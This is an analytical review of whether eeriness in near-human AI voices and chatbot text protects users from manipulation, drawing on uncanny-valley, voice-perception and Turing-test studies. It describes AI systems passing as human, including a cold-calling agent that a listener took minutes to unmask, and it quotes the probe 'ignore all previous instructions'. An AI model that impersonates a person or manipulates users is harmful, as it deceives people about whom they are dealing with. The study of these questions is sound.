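# Does uncanniness in AI text and voice protect users from manipulation?

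## The argument that eerie machines keep users on guard

The uncanny valley is a hypothesis about how people respond to things that are almost human. Masahiro Mori (1927–2025), a Japanese professor of robotics, proposed it in 1970. He suggested that people like a machine more as it comes to resemble a person, but find it eerie when the resemblance is very close, and like it again only when the resemblance is complete. Mori had robots and artificial hands in mind. Later writers have applied the idea to synthetic speech and chatbot text, and *From robots to chatbots* argues that eeriness need not be limited to one of the senses.

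Some of these writers conclude that if an almost-human machine makes people uneasy, the unease may keep them from trusting it too much, and so protect them from anyone who would use the machine against them. Concern about such trust is common. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues warn in *All Too Human?* that users may form emotional connections to human-like AI and come to rely on it too much. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) lists overtrust and manipulation among the risks of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to a machine. According to the protection argument, human-likeness also counteracts these risks as long as it is imperfect.

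### Mori's curve

Mori's essay appeared in *Energy*, a journal of the oil company Esso's Japanese arm. It opens with functions that only rise, such as a car's speed as the driver presses the accelerator further. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation, argues that affinity for robots instead rises and falls, like the altitude of a hiker who has to cross valleys on the way to a summit.

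The horizontal axis of Mori's graph is the degree of similarity to a human being, from 0 to 100 percent. The vertical axis is *shinwakan*, or affinity, running from negative to positive. Neither axis has fixed intervals, as Robertson (2020) points out in *No Place for Robots* after consulting the Japanese original, and Mori placed objects on them by speculation. An industrial robot, an arm without a face or legs, lies near the origin because people feel almost nothing for it. A toy robot stands on the first hill because children grow attached to such toys. The curve then dips. Mori's example is a prosthetic hand with veins and fingerprints that looks real at first sight. When someone shakes it and feels a cold, boneless grip, affinity drops below zero. The curve then climbs again, past the puppets of Japan's *bunraku* theatre, to a healthy human being at the top.

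Movement makes both the hills and the valley steeper. Mori mentions a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that smiled with 29 pairs of artificial muscles. At half speed, the smile turned creepy. This example is the closest the essay comes to discussing speech, where bad timing can also spoil an otherwise good imitation.

It is less clear whether any machine ever crosses the valley. The Japan Times (2022) gives the usual account, in which a robot leaves the valley once nobody can distinguish it from a person. But MacDorman (2025), who translated Mori's essay, argues in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* that Mori believed androids cannot become indistinguishable from people. Mori's own wording is milder. He warned that trying for the second peak was risky and advised designers to aim for the first with deliberately nonhuman designs, just as eyeglasses are attractive without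 looking like eyes. The prediction that eeriness will disappear as machines improve depends on the popular reading, in which machines do cross.

Translators have had more trouble with the vertical axis. There is little dispute that *bukimi*, the word for the bottom of the valley, means eeriness, although the phrase "uncanny valley" has stuck since Jasia Reichardt used it in a 1978 book on robots (Kageki, 2012, *An Uncanny Mind*). *Shinwakan*, the name of the axis, is an unconventional word with no direct English equivalent. *Aspects of visual avatar appearance* divides it into *shinwa*, friendship or amicability, and *kan*, feeling. The most common early translation was "familiarity", which makes no sense below zero because nothing can be less familiar than something totally new. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*,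 list "likability" among the alternatives and settle on "affinity", as the 2012 translation does. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* glosses the word as social presence and connection. None of these translations means trust, so Mori's curve does not by itself show that people disbelieve the machines they dislike.

Mori thought the eerie feeling had a protective purpose, though he admitted that he had not considered the matter deeply. He called it part of the instinct for self-preservation and added in a note that it guards against nearby dangers, such as corpses and members of other species. *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley* sets out a similar explanation, common in the later literature, that people recoil from an imperfect human figure because it looks like a person with a disease. Such an instinct would protect people from infection, but Mori did not make the further claim that it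 would also keep them from believing a lie on the telephone. He later described the valley as advice to designers rather than a scientific statement.

### Feeling, judging, trusting and obeying

Much of the argument's appeal comes from running together several things that can occur separately.

Uncanniness, or eeriness, is the unease people feel towards something almost human but slightly wrong. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* describes it as a feeling close to what people mean by creepy, strange or cold. It differs from detection, which is the correct judgement that a machine made the voice or text. If a bank's telephone assistant introduces itself as automated and then takes a breath in the middle of a word, a customer may shudder, but she learns nothing from the shudder. A father who mistakes a voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person, for his daughter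 may neither feel uneasy nor detect the machine. A nervous person reading from a script can also sound eerie with no machine involved.

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a speaker or system. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), a review of 53 studies on eeriness and trust, cites a widely used definition that divides trust into belief in the other's ability, good intentions and integrity. Eeriness might weaken one of these beliefs without affecting the others. For example, a patient can find a medical chatbot creepy and still believe that it knows more than she does about drug doses.

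Reliance is acting on what a speaker or system says, and it can differ from stated trust. For example, a clerk might get a call from someone who claims to be the company's director and demands a payment before noon. The clerk thinks the caller sounds wrong and has little trust in the call, but he relies on it completely and pays, because he is more afraid of refusing a real director than of obeying a false one.

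Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a source and how reliable the source is. People can err by overrelying, which means following a source when it is wrong or does not serve their interests, or by rejecting good advice. Manipulation, unlike honest persuasion, influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. A machine can manipulate someone who knows it is a machine, for instance through flattery, so recognising a machine does not by itself protect a user from manipulation.

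### The argument in six premises

With these terms in place the protection argument can take an explicit form:

1. AI voices and text that come close to human ones, without quite matching them, feel eerie.
2. Eeriness lowers trust.
3. Lower trust changes what people do: they check, refuse or hang up.
4. The change falls on bad advice and dishonest speakers more than on good ones.
5. The signal fades as systems improve.
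6. A deliberate cue could replace it.

If the first four premises are true, imperfect AI protects its users against manipulation. According to the last two, this protection is running out, but designers or lawmakers could restore it.

Most people who have made the argument use only some of these steps. A Japan Times article on virtual worlds included nearly all of them. It suggested that the creepy response might be "a kind of self-defense mechanism" and that people would be more open to manipulation once virtual humans no longer seemed uncanny. Louis Rosenberg, a developer of augmented reality, told the newspaper that he feared artificial agents that would use a person's interests, beliefs and temperament to sway them in conversation. He proposed requiring virtual humans to look not quite human, so that they trigger the uncanny response. He preferred this to a dress code or another visible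 mark because the response is "visceral and subconscious". Wells, in *Why we should be thankful for the uncanny valley*, likewise described a built-in "reality alarm system" that good deepfakes no longer trigger.

Both of those were about images. The blogger Brajeshwar makes the argument most plainly for voice and text in *The Uncanny Valley*. He describes a voice that almost breathes and a paragraph that almost thinks, and concludes that when something feels off, "the feeling is the signal." The marketing writer Godin (2026), also in a piece called *The Uncanny Valley*, adds an evolutionary story. He proposes an "imposter alert" alongside an alarm at corpses, which extends the argument from avoiding infection to detecting deception, a step Mori's essay doesn't take.

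This is the strong version of the argument, in which uncanniness reliably appears when there is something to fear and people do well to obey it. The weak version is that uncanniness sometimes prompts a useful check, as when an odd pause leads someone to ring back on a number they know. Godin himself is closer to the weak version in a later post, *The creep fades* (2026), where he writes that warnings differ, that people have to decide which ones to ignore, and that a warning can fade while the problem remains. A single useful check is enough to make the weak version true, but not to justify a rule like Rosenberg's, which would make machines unpleasant for everybody on the assumption that the unpleasantness protects them.

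The claim that eeriness protects users is often confused with a claim about detection. When Block, Jack Dorsey's company, presented a speech model called Dessa that laughs and interrupts like a person, Croucher (2026) argued in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* that listeners could tell at once from the old robotic voice that nobody was there. A flat, mechanical voice falls on the near side of Mori's valley, so it need not feel eerie, and it could alert a listener who felt perfectly comfortable. Mori also emphasized knowing what is real. He told The Japan Times that a creepy virtual world becomes a problem only when the person in it cannot tell that it is imaginary.

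### Why the argument needs every premise

The first premise is that current AI voices and chatbots are eerie, which is what would warn users. If they are not, because they have already crossed the uncanny valley or because text never had one, then eeriness can't protect anyone, and the rest of the argument could apply only to older machines.

Human-likeness can both raise and lower trust, which complicates the second premise. Alipour and colleagues describe how human-like features raise trust by making a machine feel familiar and approachable, while excessive likeness can lower it by leading people to expect human behaviour that the machine then fails to deliver. An eerie voice may well inspire less trust than a perfect one but more than a tinny one. Eeriness would then offset only part of the trust that human-likeness had created. Tavus, which sells human-like AI, accepts the premise that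 eeriness lowers trust. It tells customers that tiny mismatches "erode trust and slow adoption", and treats them as a defect to remove.

The clerk who pays is the reason for the third premise. Distrust that never reaches behaviour protects nobody, however sincerely people report it.

The fourth premise, that eeriness is linked to dishonesty, is the one proponents most often leave out, but the strong version of the argument needs it. Suppose that a person gets 100 calls from AI voices, 90 honest and 10 manipulative, and would have acted on all of them. Unease now makes her refuse three in ten of each kind, so she escapes 3 manipulative calls and loses 27 honest ones. Of the calls she still acts on, 63 are honest and 7 are manipulative, the same nine to one ratio as before. She is more cautious and comes to less harm, but she is no better calibrated. The result could be worse, because eeriness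 depends on the quality of the imitation, not the intentions behind it, and a fraudster has every motive to pay for the best voice on the market while a town library makes do with a cheap one. If she refuses three in ten honest calls and only one in ten manipulative ones, the ratio among the calls she acts on falls to seven to one.

Unlike the other five premises, the fifth could be false without weakening the guard, which would then last and need no replacement. The signal might fade in two ways, which call for different remedies. Machines may improve until there is nothing odd left to notice, or people may get used to the oddness. Godin thinks the second is already happening with AI-style prose, which people read so often that they begin to write it. A new cue would help in the first case, but in the second, people might get used to that cue too. The unease may also shift to a different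 trigger. McCombs School of Business' *Climbing Out of the Uncanny Valley* suggests that users may come to find content creepy because it is too polished.

The sixth premise depends on how the natural signal protected people. If the eerie feeling itself protected them, a label that merely informs is a poor substitute, and Rosenberg is right to want machines that disturb. If recognizing the machine was enough, eeriness was never necessary, and a pleasant machine that no one could mistake for a person would work as well. *An Uncanny Moat* (Boris the Brave, 2024) takes the second view. It starts from the uncanny valley but ends by asking for chatbots with the manners of a fusty butler or an autotuned burr, "impossible to confuse with a real person". This is in effect Mori's advice to stay on the first hill, before the valley.

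When the technology was poor, its accidental faults showed in everyone's machines, including those used by swindlers. A deliberate cue appears only where designers choose to add it or the law requires them to, and this difference matters a good deal for manipulation. Boris the Brave concedes that his proposal would not fix scams, and Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, do not expect scammers to follow theirs.

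## Whether synthetic voices sound eerie

Most experiments have found that when people rate a range of synthetic and human voices, the more human a voice sounds, the less eerie it seems, with no rise in eeriness for voices that are almost human. Researchers still often assume that voices have an uncanny valley. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) treats it as accepted and says that almost human speech with small irregularities can cause discomfort or distrust.

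This is a problem for the protection argument, whose first premise is that eeriness peaks just short of a perfect imitation, where a machine could plausibly fool someone. If the tinniest voices are the eeriest, people feel most uneasy when nobody would mistake the machine for a person, and less uneasy as the imitation becomes good enough to deceive them.

### Studies that found no valley

In *The Human Takes It All*, Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020) expected to find an uncanny valley, but listeners who thought a synthetic voice sounded more human also found it less eerie. In 2018 and 2019, the researchers played 95 adults short clips of three female voices (IBM's Watson speech software, the humanoid robot Sophia, and a native English speaker), each reading the same five lines from Sophia's interviews. Listeners rated the two synthetic voices about twice as eerie as the human one. Perceived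 human-likeness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in eeriness.

This last result compares listeners who heard the same voice, and someone who dislikes a voice may mark it down on everything. *Robot Voices in Daily Life* (Schreibelmayr and Mara, 2022) compared different voices instead. In a laboratory in Linz, Austria, each of 163 participants heard one of five German-speaking voices talk about robots for just over two minutes. One voice belonged to a professional speaker, and two came from Amazon's and Microsoft's speech software. The other two were altered versions of the Amazon voice, one with a metallic echo and one with a cartoonish high pitch.

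| Study | Voice | Human-likeness | Eeriness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühne and colleagues (scales from 1 to 7) | Watson | 2.67 | 3.77 |
| | Sophia | 2.94 | 3.79 |
| | Human | 6.42 | 1.89 |
| Schreibelmayr and Mara (scales from 1 to 5) | Amazon, metallic | 1.52 | 3.45 |
| | Amazon, cartoonish | 1.65 | 3.32 |
| | Microsoft | 1.99 | 2.82 |
| | Amazon | 2.19 | 2.41 |
| | Human | 3.85 | 2.14 |

In the Linz experiment, Schreibelmayr and Mara cut the breaths out of a human recording so that the speaker would pass for synthetic, and they told every participant that the voice belonged to a service robot. The edited recording is a fair stand-in for an almost perfect synthetic voice, and it was the least eerie of the five voices tested.

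Ross, Corley and Lai (2024), in *Is there an uncanny valley for speech?*, came closest to finding an exception to steady improvement. They manipulated synthetic voices built from one speaker's recordings and found that approval generally rose with realism but may have levelled off slightly partway. Listeners rated every voice below 50 percent for human-likeness on average, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how people react to very nearly human voices.

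The other two studies have a similar gap. Kühne and colleagues tested no voice that scored between about 3 and 6.4 on their seven-point scale of human-likeness, and Schreibelmayr and Mara tested none between 2.2 and 3.9 on their five-point scale. Neither experiment could have detected a sharp rise in eeriness within those gaps.

### A valley of damaged voices

Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley*, set out four possible reasons why earlier studies had found no valley:

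- Voices have no uncanny valley.
- The voices covered a wide enough range, but none of them was of the kind that falls into the valley.
- The synthetic voices were too crude to reach the drop.
- The range began at the bottom of the valley, so that researchers saw only the climb out of it.

If synthetic voices had not yet reached the drop, better technology would make them eerier before it made them pleasant. Designers could stop worrying about the drop if voices had already passed it or if it never existed.

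Diel and Lewis included human voices that do not sound normal. Fifteen came from people with severe voice disorders, such as paralysed vocal folds, and ten were recordings of healthy speakers whose pitch the researchers had distorted with software. They mixed these with ordinary healthy voices and 15 synthetic sounds, including Watson and Microsoft Azure voices, an imitation of Stephen Hawking's synthesiser and the beeps of the film robot R2-D2. Apart from the mechanical noises, every voice spoke the same two sentences, one of which was "How hard did he hit him?"

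Fifty psychology students at Cardiff University rated each sound from 0 to 100 for how eerie, strange and humanlike it was. The researchers combined the eerie and strange ratings into a score for uncanniness. Across all the voices, a curve that changes direction twice fitted the ratings better than a straight line or a simple arc. The distorted voices and the disordered ones produced separate valleys. Diel and Lewis point out that without the distorted recordings the plot would look much like Mori's, with mechanical sounds at the low end, text-to-speech voices on the hill, ill people in the valley and healthy people at the top.

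When they removed both the distorted and the disordered voices, the valley disappeared. Ratings of the remaining voices only improved as the voices became more human, although no trend was statistically significant. This supports the explanation that earlier studies had lacked eerie voices. It also means that the text-to-speech voices lay outside the valley. Students rated one Watson voice about as humanlike as a typical person's, even though they classed it as human in only 53 percent of their quick judgements.

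The experiment also included cat meows. Diel and Lewis expected distortion to be more disturbing in human speech, because people are experts in it. Distortion did raise the uncanniness of human voices more than that of cats. But the students already found normal meows much eerier than normal speech, and the distorted versions ended up about equally eerie. The larger increase for speech therefore reflects its lower starting point as much as any special sensitivity to speech. Distortion also makes words harder to understand, a problem that doesn't arise with meows.

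### Two slopes instead of one valley

In a second experiment, 35 students rated voices with graded amounts of distortion or disorder. They also judged how organic and how animate each voice seemed, and whether it had a mind. Diel and Lewis wanted to know whether the valley might really be two straight slopes laid over each other. In the version they tested for organic quality, the relation has this form:

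eeriness = a + b × human-likeness + c × organicness + d × (human-likeness × organicness)

The effect of one extra point of human-likeness is then b + d × organicness. With both b and d negative, eeriness falls as a voice becomes more human, and falls faster for voices that sound as if they come from a living body. The same drop in human-likeness therefore adds more eeriness to an organic voice than to an artificial one.

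An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a valley. Suppose that for each point a voice falls short of 100 in human-likeness, its eeriness rises by 0.3 points if it is artificial and 1.5 points if it is organic. An artificial voice with a human-likeness of 50 then has an eeriness of 15, a hoarse patient at 70 has 45, and a healthy speaker at 95 has 7.5. Plotted together, the three resemble Mori's curve, with the patient at the bottom of the valley, even though eeriness falls as human-likeness rises within each kind of voice.

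Diel and Lewis found the interaction they expected for both organic quality and animacy, and reported that models that included it fitted better than a single curve. I would give this result only limited weight.

The ratings of organicness, animacy and mind rose and fell together, so the experiment cannot separate them. By the researchers' figures, the single curve also accounted for 84 percent of the variance, compared with 62 to 65 percent for the interaction models.

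### What the feeling responds to

Diel and Lewis compared three explanations of eeriness and favoured deviation from a familiar category. People have heard so many normal voices that they process them expertly, so a departure from the usual pattern stands out and feels wrong. Both the disordered and the distorted voices depart from that pattern.

A rival theory is that people feel uneasy when they have difficulty deciding whether something is human. The students in the first experiment had to classify each voice as fast as they could. Neither their hesitation nor their disagreement with one another predicted how eerie a voice was, and they found the disordered voices eerie but no harder to classify than healthy ones. In research on images, a review by Kätsyri and colleagues also found no support for a link between ambiguity and dislike. *Familiar faces rendered strange*, an experiment with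 365 participants, attributes eeriness to features that differ in realism, such as real eyes in a computer-animated face, rather than to uncertainty.

The third theory, which Gray and Wegner proposed in 2012, is that machines become unnerving when they seem able to feel. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes experiments in which people found a computer more unnerving if they had read that it could feel hunger and fear than if they had read only that it could plan and act. The theory cannot explain why ill people sound eerie, since nobody is surprised that a patient has feelings. Nor does it explain why the distorted voices were much eerier than the synthetic ones, since they seemed to have no more of a mind. Still, it may matter more for voices than for robots. Jang and colleagues cite an analysis in which descriptions of a machine's feelings made little difference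 once people could see the machine. The researchers behind that analysis still thought perceived mind was important for AI without a body.

The deviation account is a problem for the protection argument because a man who rings his bank after throat surgery can sound eerie, while a fluent machine may not. This fits the explanation of eeriness as a defence against disease. Earlier research that Diel and Lewis cite found that listeners judge speakers with voice disorders more negatively on various social traits, so the false alarms also affect people who already face such reactions.

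The experiment also supports the distinction between eeriness and detection, because the students found the disordered voices eerie even though they knew the voices were human.

### Mismatch on the telephone

A voice can also contribute to eeriness when it does not match the speaker's face. Mitchell and colleagues found in 2011 that a human voice coming from a mechanical face made observers uneasy. *The audio/visual mismatch and the uncanny valley* (2011), a master's thesis at Indiana University, reports the same kind of effect when a character's face and voice differed in realism. But in two studies of animated characters, Ferstl (2021) found that a more realistic voice was preferable even when it matched the rest of the character less well.

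These results are of limited use for understanding telephone calls, where the listener sees no face. *From robots to chatbots* notes that most research on chatbot voices has used voices already attached to avatars. A clash can make a caller sound eerie only if the voice clashes with something other than a face.

Knowing that a caller is a machine may make its voice eerie. Schreibelmayr and Mara considered this before their experiment. They introduced all five voices as a robot's, so the real woman's voice should have clashed most with the description. Listeners found it the least eerie, so labelling a humanlike voice as a robot's is not enough to make it eerie. But the script was deliberately neutral, and the label may matter more when a machine professes feelings. Jang and colleagues cite a study in which people found empathetic virtual characters eerier if they believed that an AI, rather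 than a person, controlled them. One of Kühne and colleagues' listeners complained of discomfort when a computer voice claimed to have "loved" something. Such unease depends on already knowing that the speaker is a machine, so it cannot alert anyone to a machine pretending to be a person.

The tone of voice can also clash with the words or the occasion. Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025), in *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors in the acceptance*, had 50 German residents listen to mindfulness exercises read by two calm and two excited AI voices. The excited voices scored far higher for eeriness, by 1.7 standard deviations. The researchers did not test the same voices on a text that called for excitement, so these two may sound eerie whatever they read. Listeners also rated each voice on scales from "boring" to "eerie" and from "bland" to "creepy", so an excited voice might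 score higher because it was less boring or bland, even if it was not at all creepy.

If tone does matter, a mismatch between tone and words is easy to produce by accident. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) explains that in many voice agents, a language model writes the reply and a separate component speaks it with little or no knowledge of the conversation. An honest bank could easily have a cheerful voice tell a customer that her account is empty. But a fraudster who needs only one story, such as a grandson in trouble, can choose a frightened voice and keep the recording that works.

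### Newer voices

The voices in the experiments by Kühne, Schreibelmayr, and Diel and Lewis all predate the current generation. The closest to an update is another part of the mindfulness study, in which Diel and colleagues had 93 people compare a human voice actress with AI voices from the company ElevenLabs and with older Google speech software. The ElevenLabs voices were no eerier than the actress. The Google voices sounded less human than the ElevenLabs ones by more than two and a half standard deviations, but were eerier by only about half a standard deviation. Evidently, people can hear that a voice is artificial without being much disturbed.

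The difference also seemed to depend on age. Younger participants tended to find the Google voices eerier than the newer ones, while older participants did not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the average participant was only 31, so it is weak evidence about pensioners. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone gets the same warning from the same voice.

Girard and colleagues tested six commercial systems in November 2026, with voices from companies including OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs. Listeners heard a customer speak and then two versions of the reply, all through a simulated telephone line. Some listeners chose the version that sounded more like a real person, and others chose the agent they would rather talk to. The systems beat a human actor in only 19 percent of the comparisons on human-likeness but in 36 percent of those on preference.

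The experiment did not measure eeriness, but an uncanny valley should still have affected these choices, because the most human-sounding systems fell short of the actors. The voices of one company, Rime, came near the top of the six systems for human-likeness but were only average for preference. Being almost human was evidently not what put people off, because the voices of another company, Cartesia, sounded about as human, and listeners preferred them to the actors about half the time. Girard and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation for such differences, which is that a bored or curt representative may sound very human and still be someone customers would rather avoid.

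Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025), in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, asked 40 Chinese listeners to rate human speakers and clones of their voices on 16 scales. The clones scored lower on most scales, including emotional richness and human-likeness. These lower ratings don't show that the clones sounded eerie, because eeriness was not among the scales and a flat, lifeless voice can be unappealing without being creepy.

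Nobody seems to have measured how eerie people find a current voice agent while they are talking to it. Diel and colleagues' participants only listened to 30-second recordings, and Girard and colleagues' listeners judged single replies. A live agent can also answer too quickly, pause too long or interrupt at the wrong moment, which single recordings cannot show. Participants in *Talking surveys*, who spoke with an AI interviewer that had a realistic face, mostly described the conversation as natural, and the dissatisfied ones tended to complain that it was generic or repetitive. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes an unsolicited call to a radio host in Brisbane, who needed several minutes to realise that "Daniel", the caller asking about selling property, was a machine.

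## Whether chatbot text feels eerie and whether readers can recognise it

There is little evidence that ordinary chatbot text feels eerie. Researchers have prompted a model to write unsettling text, and people report discomfort with posts they believe a bot wrote. Neither result shows that almost-human writing disturbs readers more than plainly mechanical writing does. Recognising machine text is a separate ability. Most people do little better than chance at it, but some who use chatbots for their own writing are nearly always right.

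### Odd text and almost-human text

*In the Shades of the Uncanny Valley* (Ciechanowski et al., 2019) compared a text-only chatbot with one that also had an animated avatar. People found the text-only chatbot less uncanny, had fewer negative feelings about it and showed weaker physical reactions to it, so the avatar evidently caused more of the eeriness than the words did. But neither chatbot could write like a current language model, so the experiment could not show how people react to nearly human text.

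Kishnani (2025), in an MIT master's thesis also called *The Uncanny Valley*, tested text alone with a much more fluent model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sixty people, mainly MIT graduate students, typed to an unseen partner for five minutes. Twenty chatted with GPT-4o, which was instructed to converse "like you are human but not quite" and to be in the uncanny valley. Another 20 chatted with the same model, instructed to act like a human who can eat, smell and touch. The last 20 chatted with Kishnani. Everyone then filled in the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of five-point scales for people's impressions of robots.

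| Average score | Human | Human-like bot | "Uncanny" bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 3.38 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Liveliness | 3.58 | 3.45 | 2.64 |
| Likeability | 4.13 | 4.07 | 3.37 |
| Intelligence | 3.94 | 3.62 | 3.07 |
| Safety | 2.82 | 2.88 | 2.80 |

Kishnani concluded that the uncanny valley occurs in text, but the scores show only that people dislike a chatbot that behaves oddly. The chatbot greeted someone with "It's curious you're here. What strange thoughts could we possibly exchange today?", and its conversations kept turning to existence and the cosmos. A human stranger who typed such things would be off-putting too.

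In an uncanny valley, one chat partner would seem more human than another but be less likeable. Kishnani's results don't show this, because likeability rose with human-likeness across all three partners. The odd bot scored lowest on both scales, with 2.20 for human-likeness and 3.37 for likeability. The other two scored 3.26 and 4.07, and 3.38 and 4.13. To find a valley, Kishnani would have needed a fourth partner that people found more mechanical than the odd bot but liked better, perhaps a bank's menu bot with a few stock replies.

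The questionnaire also did not measure eeriness. Its closest scale was safety, which covers how relaxed and comfortable people felt, and the three partners scored almost the same on it. People found the odd bot less likeable and less intelligent, but it did not make them noticeably more anxious. This counts somewhat against the idea that uncanniness protects users, though groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest difference.

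Two smaller studies are consistent with this. In a Salzburg master's thesis, *When to dehumanize a chatbot* (2025), Buechele found signs of a linear relationship between how humanlike a chatbot seemed and how strange it seemed. In *Help! Is My Chatbot Falling into the Uncanny Valley?* (2019), Skjuve and colleagues had 28 people chat with a partner and found that being unsure whether the partner was a bot did not make the experience worse. Uncanniness seemed to rise when the messages themselves became ambiguous, which could also happen with a human partner.

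The most direct search for an uncanny valley among chatbots tested their profile pictures. In *Conformity, Comfortability, and Chatbots*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden, Reitter (2026) had 83 people rate the human-likeness of 50 pictures. Other participants then chatted with a bot that had one of these pictures and rated how much they liked the bot. Reitter looked for a cubic curve (the simplest kind that can rise, fall and rise again) in how liking changed with human-likeness, and did not find one. Participants' opinion of what the bot wrote best predicted how much they liked it overall. The pictures included no photographs of real people, so the study could have missed a dip close to the human end.

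Song and Shin, in *Uncanny Valley Effects on Chatbot Trust, Purchase Intention, and Adoption Intention*, did find eeriness. They had 185 people shop for a laptop with the help of a chatbot whose avatar was either a still cartoon or a hyperrealistic animation. According to Reitter, the realistic avatar was eerier unless it looked like a celebrity. The realistic avatar also moved, unlike Reitter's pictures, and Mori expected movement to deepen the valley. The eeriness came with the avatar, which a text-only chatbot doesn't have.

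### Discomfort that follows the label

The strongest claim for an uncanny valley in text comes from *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 1,095 people two social media threads with five replies each, and asked them to click on every reply they thought a bot had written. Participants classified 42 percent of the replies correctly. They also said they felt much less comfortable reading the replies they had attributed to bots. The researchers concluded that people can feel discomfort with machine text even though they are poor at identifying it.

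The survey's design does not support that conclusion. Participants reported their comfort with each pile separately, and only after they had sorted the replies. Someone who dislikes the idea of bots will report less comfort with the "bot" pile whatever is in it. If the text itself caused unease, people who had put many bot replies in their "human" pile should have felt less comfortable with that pile. As a rough check, the researchers' own regression showed practically no relation between how well people sorted the replies and how comfortable they felt with the supposedly human ones. The discomfort therefore seems to arise only after people believe a reply came from a bot, which is too late to warn them.

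Readers who do not know the source sometimes prefer AI writing to human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people identified AI poems correctly only 46.6 percent of the time and rated them higher than human poems for rhythm and beauty. If almost-human verse were eerie, one would expect readers to rate it lower.

People tended to call replies human, but about 85 percent of the posts in the pool the researchers drew from came from bots. Response bias, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the text, can push accuracy below half when the other answer is usually right, so the 42 percent does not mean that people would do better by tossing a coin.

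### Judging a partner in conversation

Most studies of recognition ask people which text a machine wrote and don't measure eeriness. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 of these games, each lasting up to five minutes, with 284 undergraduates and paid online workers.

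The results depended heavily on the model's instructions. When the prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 little more than to convince the judge that it was human, judges picked it over the real person in 36 percent of games. When the prompt also described a persona, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, the figure rose to 73 percent. With the same change, Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 38 to 56 percent. Judges picked the older GPT-4o, with the minimal prompt, in 21 percent of games.

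Judges who noticed no difference would have picked the machine as the human about half the time. These judges picked it 73 percent of the time, so they noticed something, and it led them to the wrong partner. One judge, who was 87 percent confident, explained that "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." A was GPT-4.5 and B was a person. The protection argument relies on a very similar sense that something is only imitating a human being, but this judge had that sense about the person.

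Judges mostly made small talk, and they usually explained their verdicts by style or conversational flow. They did better when they said something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did so. Someone who isn't suspicious has no reason to make such checks.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to be better at telling a chatbot from a human in their own language, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and because spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. In May 2026, 36 people each judged a human and ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own instructions for the role. In their final verdicts, 17 people were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

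The Finnish judges were wrong most often when they relied on language. In the 58 rounds where they judged mainly by wording or grammar, wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. Colloquial speech was their favourite sign of a human. One judge, for example, cited a missing comma and a word like "gonna". Questions that drew on known limits of language models worked better, but judges used them in only 24 rounds.

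Untrained readers have long had trouble with such rules of thumb. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked people to judge whether short self-descriptions, of the kind found on dating and job sites, were written by a person or a language model. Accuracy was between 50 and 52 percent across six experiments with 4,600 participants, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. People assumed, for example, that personal pronouns were a sign of a human author (*LLM or Human?*, 2026), although a model can use them just as easily.

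Later results are mixed but mostly poor:

- **Short chats.** *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They were right in 68 percent of games overall and in 60 percent of games against bots.
- **News.** Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human articles from those of six language models.
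- **Many kinds of text.** Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly above chance.

The last figure slightly understates how well readers can recognise chatbot text. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers, not the number of texts they judged, so a study in which two readers were 97 and 99 percent accurate on application statements counts as inconclusive. Many of the other studies had fewer than 25 readers.

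In one study in the review, participants who knew beforehand that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who did not. The study had only 21 participants, all women, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The finding is still directly relevant to everyday use, because judges in a Turing test always know that one partner is a machine, while someone who gets a friendly message from a stranger usually has no such warning.

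### Readers who have learned the signs

Some people recognise AI writing very well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by a language model from the same headlines. Four readers who never used language models, or did not use them for writing, labelled 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52 percent of the human ones. Five readers who often used the models for writing correctly labelled 93 percent of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3 or 4 percent of the human ones.

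Sensitivity, or d′, puts such a pair of rates into one number that does not depend on response bias:

d′ = z(share of AI texts labelled AI) − z(share of human texts labelled AI)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reader who labels human and AI text as AI equally often scores 0, no matter how suspicious they are. The inexperienced readers' average rates give a score of about 0.1, and the experienced readers' give more than 3. Yet the inexperienced readers' average confidence was 4 out of 5.

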